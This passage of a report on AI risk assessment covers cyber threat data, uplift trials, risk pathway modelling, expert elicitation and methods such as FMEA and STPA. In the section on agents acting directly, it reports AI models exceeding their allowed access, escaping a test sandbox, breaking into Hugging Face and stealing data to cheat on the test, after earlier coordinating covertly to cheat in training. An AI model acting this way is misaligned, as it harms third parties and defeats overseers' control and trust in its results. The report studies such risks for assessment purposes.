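Unlike AISI's test, the NCSC's announcement is evidence that people are choosing to attack real organisations with AI, but it doesn't show how much harm they caused. It gives no figure for the "marked rise". The total number of attacks may have risen by less, because some of these attackers would probably have attacked by hand without AI. Part of the rise may also be due to organisations getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. It would be a mistake to attribute the rise to the ability AISI found in December, because cheap open models and old weaknesses were enough.

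This partly supports Hoffmann's finding. The attackers did not need the most capable models, but capability still mattered because the open models had to be good enough to run the tools. Real attacks seem to depend on the models ordinary attackers can get, which may lag well behind the best model in a laboratory's tests. An assessor who compared harm only with the best model's score could find a weak relationship for months before the harm caught up.

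The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) already treats the progress of the leading models as a change in the risk to every organisation. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals much, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. On that view, hospitals and banks will mostly face more of the harms they already know.

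### AI agents that acted directly

Every attack in the NCSC's report still needed a human attacker, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an intrusion that nobody had ordered. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models were taking an internal cybersecurity test when they got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

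People had set the models their task, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the intrusion. Once the test began, there were no outside choices between the capability and the break-in. As far as CSIS describes it, the harm was a compromised network and stolen test answers, and nobody was physically hurt. The chain from capability to harm was short for this kind of harm, but it may not be as short for a hospital closure.

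The count is higher if it starts earlier. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, weeks before the intrusion, models in training were mistakenly given impossible tasks and coordinated to cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had restored their means of communication, which they later used in the intrusion. OpenAI's staff could have stopped training at that point, so this was a near miss much like those before BP's accident in the Gulf of Mexico.

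Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, according to Martin. Such intrusions can happen without anyone intending them. If a company tells a model that it is in a simulation, but a setup mistake has connected it to the internet, the model may attack a real network while following its instructions.

The mistake in this example is an accident, so it affects the probability of harm and not the number of choices. It also shows how much can depend on an affordance, since the same model with the same skills and instructions could not have reached the real network if the company had isolated the test properly. Propensity matters too, because a model that stops when it notices signs of a real network will do less damage.

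In most of the summer's cases, Martin reports, the models got in by basic means. In the Hugging Face intrusion, however, the models used a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says that Astra, the model for which it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, was not involved in that intrusion. A developer that waited for that level before tightening its test environments would therefore have acted too late.

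These incidents fit Hoffmann's view that deployment matters a great deal, but that view needs qualifying for AI agents. The voice recognition software could do harm only because officials acted on its results, whereas the agents could plan and carry out a series of steps themselves. In systems like these, capability and access multiply each other's effects, so a weak correlation between capability and harm across older systems is a poor guide to the harm they could do.

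The incidents prove that such an intrusion can happen without a human attacker, but they give little idea of how often one would happen in an ordinary deployment. Companies have disclosed the tests that went wrong, but calculating a rate would also require the number that went as planned. In addition, the models had been told to attack something, which most customers never ask for.

### The same capability for different users

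CSIS's ladder and gate help explain why the evidence varies so much, because a model's distance from harm depends on the outcome and the user. The height of the gate represents how difficult the outcome is for a particular user to achieve, not how bad it would be. CSIS counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a plausible route to harm, and as significantly dangerous when it lets more people complete the route or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

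One possible harm from the AI model that finds software flaws is that a hospital loses its patient records. Four illustrative users would start at very different distances from causing that harm.

| User | What they already have | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A student learning about security | Curiosity | The student decides to do harm, picks the hospital, gets into its network and avoids being caught |
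| A criminal gang that extorts hospitals | A motive, a list of targets and a way to collect money | The gang attacks before the hospital repairs the flaw |
| An angry hospital technician | A password and knowledge of the backups | The technician decides to act |
| An AI agent running a security test with internet access | Permission to attack and the tools to do it | The agent mistakes the hospital for its target |

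The capability is loosely coupled to the harm for the student and much more tightly coupled for the gang, which has already made most of the necessary choices. The technician has only one choice left to make. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the similar point that safeguards built into a model protect less well against insiders in biology, who can get round checks on identity and permission. The agent can cause the harm without any outside choice, although the probability of that particular mistake may be very low.

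The same variation appears in biology. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This team could turn a model's design into a living virus in a few steps, but a novice would have lacked the specially adapted models, the means to produce the viruses and the laboratory to test them in.

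Better-equipped users may gain less from AI in relative terms but more in absolute terms, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues for states and groups with similar resources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a well-equipped laboratory's chance from 40 to 50 per cent. The novice's chance rises fivefold and the laboratory's by a quarter, but the novice gains 0.04 percentage points and the laboratory gains 10. It would take 250 novices to produce as many extra successes as one laboratory. A trial that reports only the ratio would make the novices look like the greater concern.

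All four uplift trials recruited novices or non-experts, who have the most to learn. Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them and because a model that could guide a beginner through the whole process would be a very serious development. But the results can't be extended to a trained virologist with a laboratory, who could spot the wrong advice that misled the novices and use the rest. GovAI urges researchers to begin piloting trials of expert uplift now, and expects trials for many of the most important threats to be substantially harder to design and run.

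## Estimating risk along the path from capability to harm

The uplift trials, simulated networks and real intrusions each cover only part of the path from an AI capability to a harm. To estimate the risk of the whole path, assessors have to order the steps and give each one a probability, or at least a range. Ordering the steps, which Wisakanto and colleagues call *risk pathway modelling*, is much less contentious than assigning the probabilities.

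### From a capability to a harm and back

Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six elements, which fit the example of the hospital attack as follows.

| Element | What it is | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A capability, knowledge domain or affordance that starts the pathway | Expertise in computer security |
| Hazard next to the source | The first dangerous thing the source makes possible | The model gives a working attack to a criminal |
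| Intermediate steps | The changes that follow | The criminal enters the network and finds the backups |
| Propagation | How the danger spreads, grows or changes between steps | Other hospitals run the same software, so the attack works there too |
| Hazard next to the harm | The last condition before somebody suffers | Staff can't open the patient records |
| Final harm | The damage, and who or what suffers it | Patients die because treatment comes too late |

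Propagation is the least familiar of these to a chemical engineer. It can change the size of the harm as well as its probability, and it needs no attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose diagnoses are slightly biased against one group of patients. The small harms add up as doctors use the system more. Other hospitals adopt similar systems, so the same group does badly everywhere, and medical practice gradually adapts to rely on the results. Assessors can seldom measure such effects directly, so they mostly have to use expert judgement, supported by any comparable cases they can find.

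Analysts can build a pathway in two directions. *Forward chaining* starts from the capability and traces what could happen next, as an event tree does. For example, skill at finding software flaws could lead to extortion, theft, sabotage and many other crimes. *Backward chaining* starts from a harm and works back to what would have to happen first, as a fault tree does. If the harm is that a hospital turns ambulances away, one cause is an attack on its records, but another is a faulty repair that the AI model suggested.

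For a loosely coupled hazard, forward chaining branches almost endlessly because the capability can lead to so many harms, and backward chaining soon reaches causes unrelated to AI, such as a power cut. An assessor who works in both directions can concentrate on the pathways where the two searches meet, and can also notice a harm that the forward search missed.

Mapping a pathway shows where somebody could intervene, even without numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence, for example a model with biological capabilities, the release of a pathogen, and mass injury, and draws the steps in between as a flowchart. But a flowchart doesn't rank pathways, so a developer with 50 of them can't use it to decide which to address first.

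### Multiplying the steps

The simplest way to estimate the risk along a pathway is to multiply Wisakanto and colleagues' three factors: P(capability exists), P(capability misused | exists) and P(harm occurs | misused). In an invented example, a developer is 90 per cent sure that its model can write a working attack on hospital software. If it can, the developer puts the probability that someone uses the model to attack a hospital in the coming year at 0.3, and the probability that such an attack kills at least one person at 0.05. The result is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0135, or about 1 in 74.

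The three factors need different evidence. Capability tests mainly inform the first, P(capability exists). In computer security, the best models can break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so this probability is close to 1 for them, and more capability testing can hardly improve the estimate. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what attackers want and how well hospitals defend themselves.

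The product also leaves out how often people try. If 20 attackers each had an independent 0.05 chance of causing a death, the chance of at least one fatal attack would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore tell assessors to fix a time frame and consider how many opportunities each step has to occur in that time. They also describe how to use a red-teaming result, such as testers getting past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, as partial evidence for one step. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that filter would have a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

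The middle factor applies only to misuse. Nobody misused OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, so estimating the risk of such incidents would require a different factor, such as the probability that a model exceeds its permissions when it has the chance.

### Bands for severity and likelihood

Few assessors could defend a figure as exact as 0.0135. Wisakanto and colleagues instead ask them to assign each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels.

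| Severity level | Deaths, at least | One of the comparisons given |
|---|---|---|
| 1: marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2: tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3: severe | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4: devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5: extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6: globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21. 21 × 34 is about 700, 700 × 55 is about 40,000, and so on. Each level is therefore wider than the one below. Other rows of the scale cover money, jobs, the environment and social order, so a scenario can rate as severe even if it kills no one. At level 1, for example, 10 million dollars of damage counts the same as one death.

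The likelihood levels run from LL-8, for anything more probable than 1 in 10, down to LL-0. Each level from LL-8 to LL-1 covers a tenfold range, with everyday comparisons to help assessors judge small probabilities. For example, LL-5, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, includes the chance that a natural pregnancy produces triplets. LL-1 ends at 1 in 100 million, but LL-0 begins at 1 in a trillion, and Wisakanto and colleagues don't explain the gap. It could matter a great deal, because a globally catastrophic scenario scores 6 at LL-1 and 0 at LL-0 in the table that converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. An assessor who thinks the scenario's probability is 1 in a billion has to choose between those scores.

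The hospital scenario has a 1 in 74 probability of causing at least one death. This puts it in LL-7 and severity level 1, which gives a risk level of 4. A worse version of the same attack might have a 1 in 2,000 probability of killing 20 people, which would put it in LL-5 and severity level 2, for a risk level of 3. The assessor records both, and the report card shows the 4.

The framework's general rule is to show the highest level, both for the scenarios in each group of capabilities or other characteristics and for the system as a whole. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues want to prevent a serious danger from being hidden by an average of many minor ones.

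This is sensible for a warning, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If five assessors made independent errors, centred on the truth and typically a factor of ten, their highest estimate would usually be more than ten times too high. On the other hand, a system with 40 scenarios at level 5 gets the same headline as a system with one, although a separate table counts them. The risk levels are also coarse. A 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths both score 7, but the expected deaths are 70 and 5,000.

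### How uncertainty builds up

Bands make it easier to be honest about a single step, but a pathway may have many steps. Take an attack with five, where the assessor knows only that each has a probability between 0.03 and 0.3. The lowest possible product is

0.03^5 = 0.0000000243, or about 2 in 100 million

and the highest is

0.3^5 = 0.00243, or about 2 in 1,000

A tenfold uncertainty in each step becomes a 100,000-fold uncertainty in the result, so the attack could fall anywhere from LL-1 to LL-6 on the framework's scale.

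The extremes are unlikely, though, if the errors are independent, because an assessor who guesses too low on one step will probably guess too high on another. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be below 0.095 as above it. The median of the product is then about 8 in a million, and the spread depends on how the errors are related.

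| Errors in the five steps | Range that contains the product 90 per cent of the time | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 in 10 million to 9 in 100,000 | About 135 |
| The same in every step | 4 in 100 million to 1.4 in 1,000 | About 32,000 |

The uncertainty is much smaller if the errors in the five estimates are independent, but assessors can't assume that they are. The same person may make all five estimates and overrate AI models in general, or the estimates may all rely on one benchmark or on the same reports from security companies. Shared errors like these also raise the average from about 2 in 100,000 to 2 in 10,000, because most of it comes from the few cases in which every step is easy. Calculating the expected harm requires this average, and the middle value would be far too low.

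Shared causes in the world create a separate problem, even for an assessor who makes no errors at all. Imagine that each of the five steps works against 10 per cent of hospitals on average. Multiplying gives 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But perhaps a tenth of hospitals are badly run, and each step succeeds there with probability 0.55, while it succeeds with probability 0.05 everywhere else. The average for each step is still 0.1, yet the probability that all five succeed at a randomly chosen hospital is

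0.1 × 0.55^5 + 0.9 × 0.05^5 ≈ 0.005

or 1 in 200. The simple product was 500 times too low, for the same reason that careless maintenance spoiled the estimate for the relief valve. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

A *Bayesian network* can include these shared causes. It is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the value of the first. Here, "how well-run the hospital is" would be a node with an arrow to each of the five steps. The assessor estimates the steps separately for well-run and badly run hospitals, and a computer combines the estimates as in the calculation above. This requires more estimates, and the network accounts only for the shared causes that somebody thought to include.

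Omitting pathways makes the total risk estimate too low, unless the estimates for the listed pathways are high enough to compensate. If an assessor lists four ways for a capability to kill people, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, the total is about 4 in 100,000. If the assessor missed six more equally likely pathways, and the pathways rarely occur together, the true total is about 10 in 100,000. This bias is probably small for the ammonia tank, where seven teams all found the most important accidents, but it could be larger than every other error for a general-purpose AI model.

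### A pilot with cybersecurity experts

Researchers have made a few serious attempts to estimate these numbers, mostly for computer crime. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could turn a benchmark score into a probability. In their scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted fake messages to staff at one of America's largest companies, gains access, installs malware (hostile software) and steals data or money. They divided the scenario into six parts and studied only one, the chance that the group succeeds in making and deploying the malware.

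The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Its designers recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with fastest times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it was the hardest one their AI model could solve. Forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25 per cent.

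The researchers used *structured expert elicitation*, which is meant to get more out of experts than simply asking them for a number. They followed the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first make a private estimate and write down their reasons. They then see each other's answers, discuss them and revise their own. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. The researchers then combine the revised estimates mathematically, even if they still differ.

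Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, and seven finished. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which left only five sets of answers for the three hardest puzzles. The experts thought that the models available then, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the criminals' chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

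Within that last range, the answers split by discussion group. For the hardest puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave final answers of 70, 70 and 75 per cent, and the two in the other group both gave 38. The group with the higher estimates argued that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group replied that a puzzle is a neat, isolated problem, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that using an AI model well is itself a rare skill.

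This is only about a twofold difference. But if experts disagreed by a factor of two on all six parts of the scenario, always in the same direction, their estimates of yearly damage would differ by a factor of 64.

The set-up may have influenced the answers. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, and some said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. They also had to guess details the scenario left out, such as how well the company defended itself and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. One expert lowered their estimate of the criminals' chance for the easiest puzzle from 75 per cent to 30 after the discussion. Some of the spread therefore came from the wording rather than disagreement about AI.

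### Nine models of cyber misuse

The same research group, SaferAI, then built complete pathways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Each model uses the four factors in the group's general method to estimate the expected yearly loss in dollars.

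A Bayesian network connects these factors to the AI model's ability. At the top is B, the hardest task that the model can complete on the relevant benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench, which consists of flaws in real software. Arrows lead from it to the number of attackers, the damage and each step of the attack. The probability that an attack with n steps succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

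where s₁ means that the first step works. The experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one has succeeded, which deals with some of the dependence between them.

The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A *Monte Carlo simulation* then draws a random value for every factor from these ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times to show the spread of possible results. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, so someone who is optimistic about one step stays optimistic about the rest. This keeps at least some of the shared error that independent draws would have cancelled out.

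The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts made estimates for only one of the nine models, on ransomware against small companies. Even this one model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then a second round. For the other eight models, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

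In the ransomware model, the human and simulated experts gave similar estimates of probabilities, within 6 per cent on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by up to 70 per cent. Because the factors are multiplied together, if all three quantities were 70 per cent lower, the estimated loss would be 0.3^3, or 0.027, of the human figure, about 37 times smaller. In the actual results, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

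Seven of the nine models showed a higher risk with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across all the models, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

Some of these results are less reliable than they look. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, so the phishing estimate is extrapolated from tests of a different ability. AI seemed to *reduce* the risk in two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but those reductions are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which alone can lower an average.

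To see why, take the formula that the researchers used for the average of a quantity with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline has low, most likely and high estimates of 1, 10 and 100 attackers, which give a weighted average of 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The risk appears to drop by more than half, even though the most likely number is the same.

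Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models also became outdated quickly. Their upper case, an AI system that can do every task in the benchmarks, was hypothetical in 2025 but is probably the better guide to attackers in late 2026 who have access to the best systems. The human experts were also least certain about this case.

Some researchers use methods that don't multiply probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe a cyber analysis by Rodriguez and others (2025), separate from the follow-up to the laboratory trial, which drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Rodriguez and others looked for steps that use at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and examined how much AI reduces the resources needed for them. Resource use may be easier to observe than probabilities, but it doesn't show how much damage would follow.

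### Checking the estimates

Experts are *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about nine in ten of their 90 per cent ranges should contain the true value. Neither cyber study could test this, because nobody knows the true values. The later one tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people probably should when their colleagues disagree with them. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts therefore adjusted their confidence much more than others, but this is little evidence of accuracy. An expert who is right when everyone else is wrong would do badly on this measure, and the whole group could be far from the truth.

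Some experts also made plain mistakes. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which the discussion stage of the IDEA protocol made people's answers more accurate, so the structure is probably worth using, but the answers about AI may still be poor. The seven teams at the ammonia plant had a real site and decades of failure records, and many of their frequency estimates still differed by a factor of ten or a hundred. AI assessors have much less data and are unlikely to do better. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart, and reviewers of their framework suggested that assessors do calibration exercises first.

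A sceptic can therefore object that these estimates are guesses in a precise form. A risk level of 6 looks like a measurement, and a manager who sees it on a report card may not know that it came from multiplying five people's hunches together. A developer can also mislead itself by choosing the lower end of a defensible range at every step, which greatly lowers the product even though no single choice looks wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade the results.

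Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that verbal ones are worse. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can refute a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses hardly change, the model clearly needs revising. This is a good argument when the harms are common, as with ransomware, although it may still be hard to tell how much of any change is due to AI.

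The argument is much weaker for rare disasters, and broad probability bands weaken it further. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly probability of an AI-assisted epidemic between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The chance of 30 years without one is 97 per cent at the lower end and 74 per cent at the upper end. Going that long without one would be unsurprising either way, and the AI system in question would be out of use long before the 30 years were up.

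People can check the reasoning straight away. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record the evidence for each step, its quality, their assumptions and possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. An outsider can then see when an estimate depends on an outdated benchmark, or on the belief that criminals will never get the best models, and redo the calculation without it.

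The malware pilot was useful in this way despite its tiny sample. It traced the gap between 38 and 70 per cent to a specific disagreement about whether solving hacking puzzles shows that an AI model can help with real malware. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, and recommend uplift studies instead, which compare how well people make malware with and without AI. If AI turned out not to help, the group with the higher estimate would have to lower it, and anyone with the risk model could work out how far the total should fall.

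## Whether the type of coupling should decide the assessment method

Estimates of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, so it is tempting to conclude that chemical engineers' methods don't suit AI capabilities at all. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Classical methods of risk assessment need a bounded system, known pathways to harm and stable failure rates.
2. Loosely coupled hazards lack all three.
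3. A method that lacks its inputs misses risks or misstates them.

If these premises are all true, AI capabilities need a different method, since most of them are loosely coupled to harm. Khlaaf and the *STPA Handbook* both support parts of the argument, although their criticisms concern software and complexity rather than hazard–harm coupling. Each premise is partly true, but together they don't show that the type of coupling should determine the choice of method.

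### What classical methods need

The first premise fits failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) best. An analyst using FMEA divides a system into parts, writes down what each part is for and lists the ways it could fail, with the cause and the effect on the whole system. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the scores:

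risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

If the level gauge on the ammonia tank sticks, the scores might be 5, 2 and 3, which multiply to 30 out of a possible 125. Engineers deal with the highest numbers first, but these numbers only rank the failures. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a scale on which an occurrence score of 1 means a probability of 0.01 per cent and a score of 5 means 50 per cent, so a failure that is 5,000 times as likely gets a number only five times as high.

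To score occurrence, the analyst has to know how often the part fails. Khlaaf explains that engineers can measure this for hardware because its parts fail more or less at random. Software failures are systematic. If two parts of a program sometimes change the same data at the same moment, the error will recur whenever the timing allows, until somebody changes the design. FMEA also concentrates on single parts, so analysts can miss accidents caused by how parts work together. The *STPA Handbook* extends the objection about randomness to fault trees and event trees, because their probabilities assume random failures, and neither software nor people fail randomly.

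But some classical methods, such as listing deviations in a HAZOP, need no failure rates. Touzet and colleagues describe how nuclear regulators also require a plant to stay within its limits during a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a sudden loss of coolant combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. Similarly, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead produce evidence such as the measured strength of the hull.

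These pass-or-fail methods still need a finite list of accidents, and Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can write one for advanced AI. A general-purpose model has too many possible behaviours, it may get around a safety rule, and nobody can safely test a catastrophe such as losing control of it. Touzet and colleagues nevertheless want firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, and call for research into provably safe AI systems.

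### Which hazards lack these inputs

The three parts of coupling affect the inputs to a risk assessment differently. If a hazard can lead to many different harms, nobody can list every pathway. If harm depends on people's choices, the rates are less stable, because attackers change their methods and defenders respond. A low probability of harm does not in itself prevent an estimate. One day's exposure to asbestos seldom hurts anyone, but decades of health records let assessors estimate the risk.

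Statistics can sometimes be useful even when a hazard depends on people's choices. Touzet and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method that uses simulations to estimate a company's expected loss from cyber risk in dollars. The cyber insurance industry has pushed for figures like this. Practical versions of the method often assume that the factors are independent and that extreme losses are very rare, so they can understate the damage from an attack that spreads across many companies. This makes them more useful for everyday crime than for rare disasters.

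Assessments of chemical plants sometimes lack the inputs too. If Union Carbide was right that a worker deliberately put water into the tank at Bhopal, no one could have predicted it from a table of valve failures. An engineer assessing sabotage has to ask who would want to do it and who could get in, much as an AI assessor does.

Some AI hazards have short causal chains and growing data. A controller that operates a plant's valves has a limited set of commands, and engineers know most of the ways the ammonia could escape. A company that runs thousands of AI agents a day could get a rough failure rate by counting how often one exceeds its permissions, although the rate might change with the next model. The second premise is therefore true of a downloadable model with expert knowledge of computer security, but mostly false of the valve controller. The type of coupling is a better guide to the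 available inputs than whether the system uses AI.

### Whether the wrong method misses more

The third premise seems obvious, and clear examples support it. The fault tree for the ammonia pipe gave a frequency almost six times too low when it treated two linked failures as independent. The *STPA Handbook* describes the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software processed this signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, so an analyst looking only for broken parts could easily have missed the danger.

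STPA, which models a system as a set of control loops, is meant to find such accidents. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is given when it shouldn't be, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
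4. Work out why each of these might happen, for example because of a wrong reading or a bad requirement.

According to the *STPA Handbook*, every comparison with older methods has found that STPA identifies all the accident scenarios they do and many more, at lower cost. Sulaman and colleagues got a more modest result. They compared the methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. By their count, 13 were common to both, 8 came only from FMEA and 9 only from STPA. (Their matching table actually lists 11 that came only from STPA, because two of its broader hazards each cover two from FMEA.)

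If the third premise were generally true, FMEA should have done badly on the software, but Sulaman and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods there. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals, but analysts using it alone would have missed eight hazards. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do. The study covers one small system, so it can't show which method is better in general, but it does show that analysts can get useful results from a method whose assumptions don't quite hold.

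The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because even if FMEA lacks what it needs, its replacement may lack something too. Developers have most of what capability tests need, since they have the model and can write the tasks, but these tests don't estimate risk. A full risk estimate needs the same probabilities that FMEA lacks.

### Four methods applied to two AI systems

| Method | What it needs | What it yields |
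|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of parts and how often each one fails | A ranking of failures |
| STPA | A diagram of commands and feedback | Dangerous commands, their causes and rules to prevent them, without probabilities |
| Capability threshold | A test of an ability and a level that triggers action | A decision to add safeguards or stop |
| Full risk estimate | Pathways to harm, with a probability and severity for each | The probability of a given amount of harm |

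Suppose an AI controller operates the valves at the ammonia plant. FMEA works well for the gauges, pumps and valves around it but badly for the controller's decisions, because opening the wrong valve is a failure with no recorded rate and many possible causes.

STPA reveals more here. Closing a valve is safe after a pipe break, but if the controller closes two valves with liquid ammonia between them, the trapped liquid may burst the pipe. The same command can therefore prevent a leak or cause one, depending on when the controller gives it. An analyst could derive a rule that the controller must never close both valves while the section between them is full, and engineers could enforce it with a simple device that doesn't rely on AI.

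A capability threshold for the plant's controller would have to be a minimum standard, such as fewer than one wrong command in 10,000, because the operators should worry that the controller isn't capable enough, whereas developers usually worry when a model becomes too capable. To be 95 per cent confident that the controller meets this standard, the operators would need about 30,000 test commands without a mistake, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. The tests would also have to resemble real operation, including the long calm periods in which some older controllers drifted out of adjustment.

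A full risk estimate shows whether that standard is strict enough. Suppose the controller gives 100 critical commands a year, operators fail to correct a wrong one a tenth of the time, the wind blows towards the houses a quarter of the time, and the cloud kills a particular resident with probability 0.4 if it arrives. The resident's yearly risk is

100 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. This already reaches HSE's limit for a member of the public, before counting any other danger on the site. The operators would need a better controller, or the simple device.

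Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose model with expert knowledge of computer security. An analyst can use FMEA to examine parts such as the filter that blocks dangerous requests. In an example of FMEA for AI, Touzet and colleagues list deception as a failure of the training meant to make a model safe. They call its occurrence "low but non-zero", which is a judgement rather than a measured rate. The larger problem is that a model that writes a working attack may not have failed.

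STPA handles this better, because an analyst can include the company, its filter and the staff who monitor use. Touzet and colleagues give an example in which an automatic filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous biology protocol, and a human steps in too late to override it. The company might prevent this by delaying answers to such requests until someone has checked them. This works only while the company controls the model. Once people can download it, the company can't issue commands or get feedback, so STPA mainly shows that the company has lost control.

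For this model, a capability threshold is the easiest of the four methods to apply. A full estimate can include the attackers and the hospitals' defences, but its range may be too wide to support a decision.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) advise companies not to rely on any single technique. They chose ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power, leaving out those designed for hardware reliability. The ten include STPA, but they only "encouraged" its use, while they "strongly recommended" risk taxonomies and structured expert forecasts.

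### Capability thresholds and tripwires

Supporters of capability thresholds want to act before anyone gets hurt. A developer doesn't have to wait for an outbreak to test whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds that the results of such tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates, which makes them a practical trigger for a quick response.

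Karnofsky (2024) develops this idea for the Carnegie Endowment in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. It is based on *if-then commitments*, under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place or delay the model. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a *tripwire*. Karnofsky suggests six. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one is the ability to make mass persuasion much cheaper, and one is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

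A good tripwire should correspond to a believable threat that could arrive fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or at least a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. The damage has to remain likely after society responds. A model that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first losses. Choosing a threshold therefore still requires some analysis of how a capability leads to harm.

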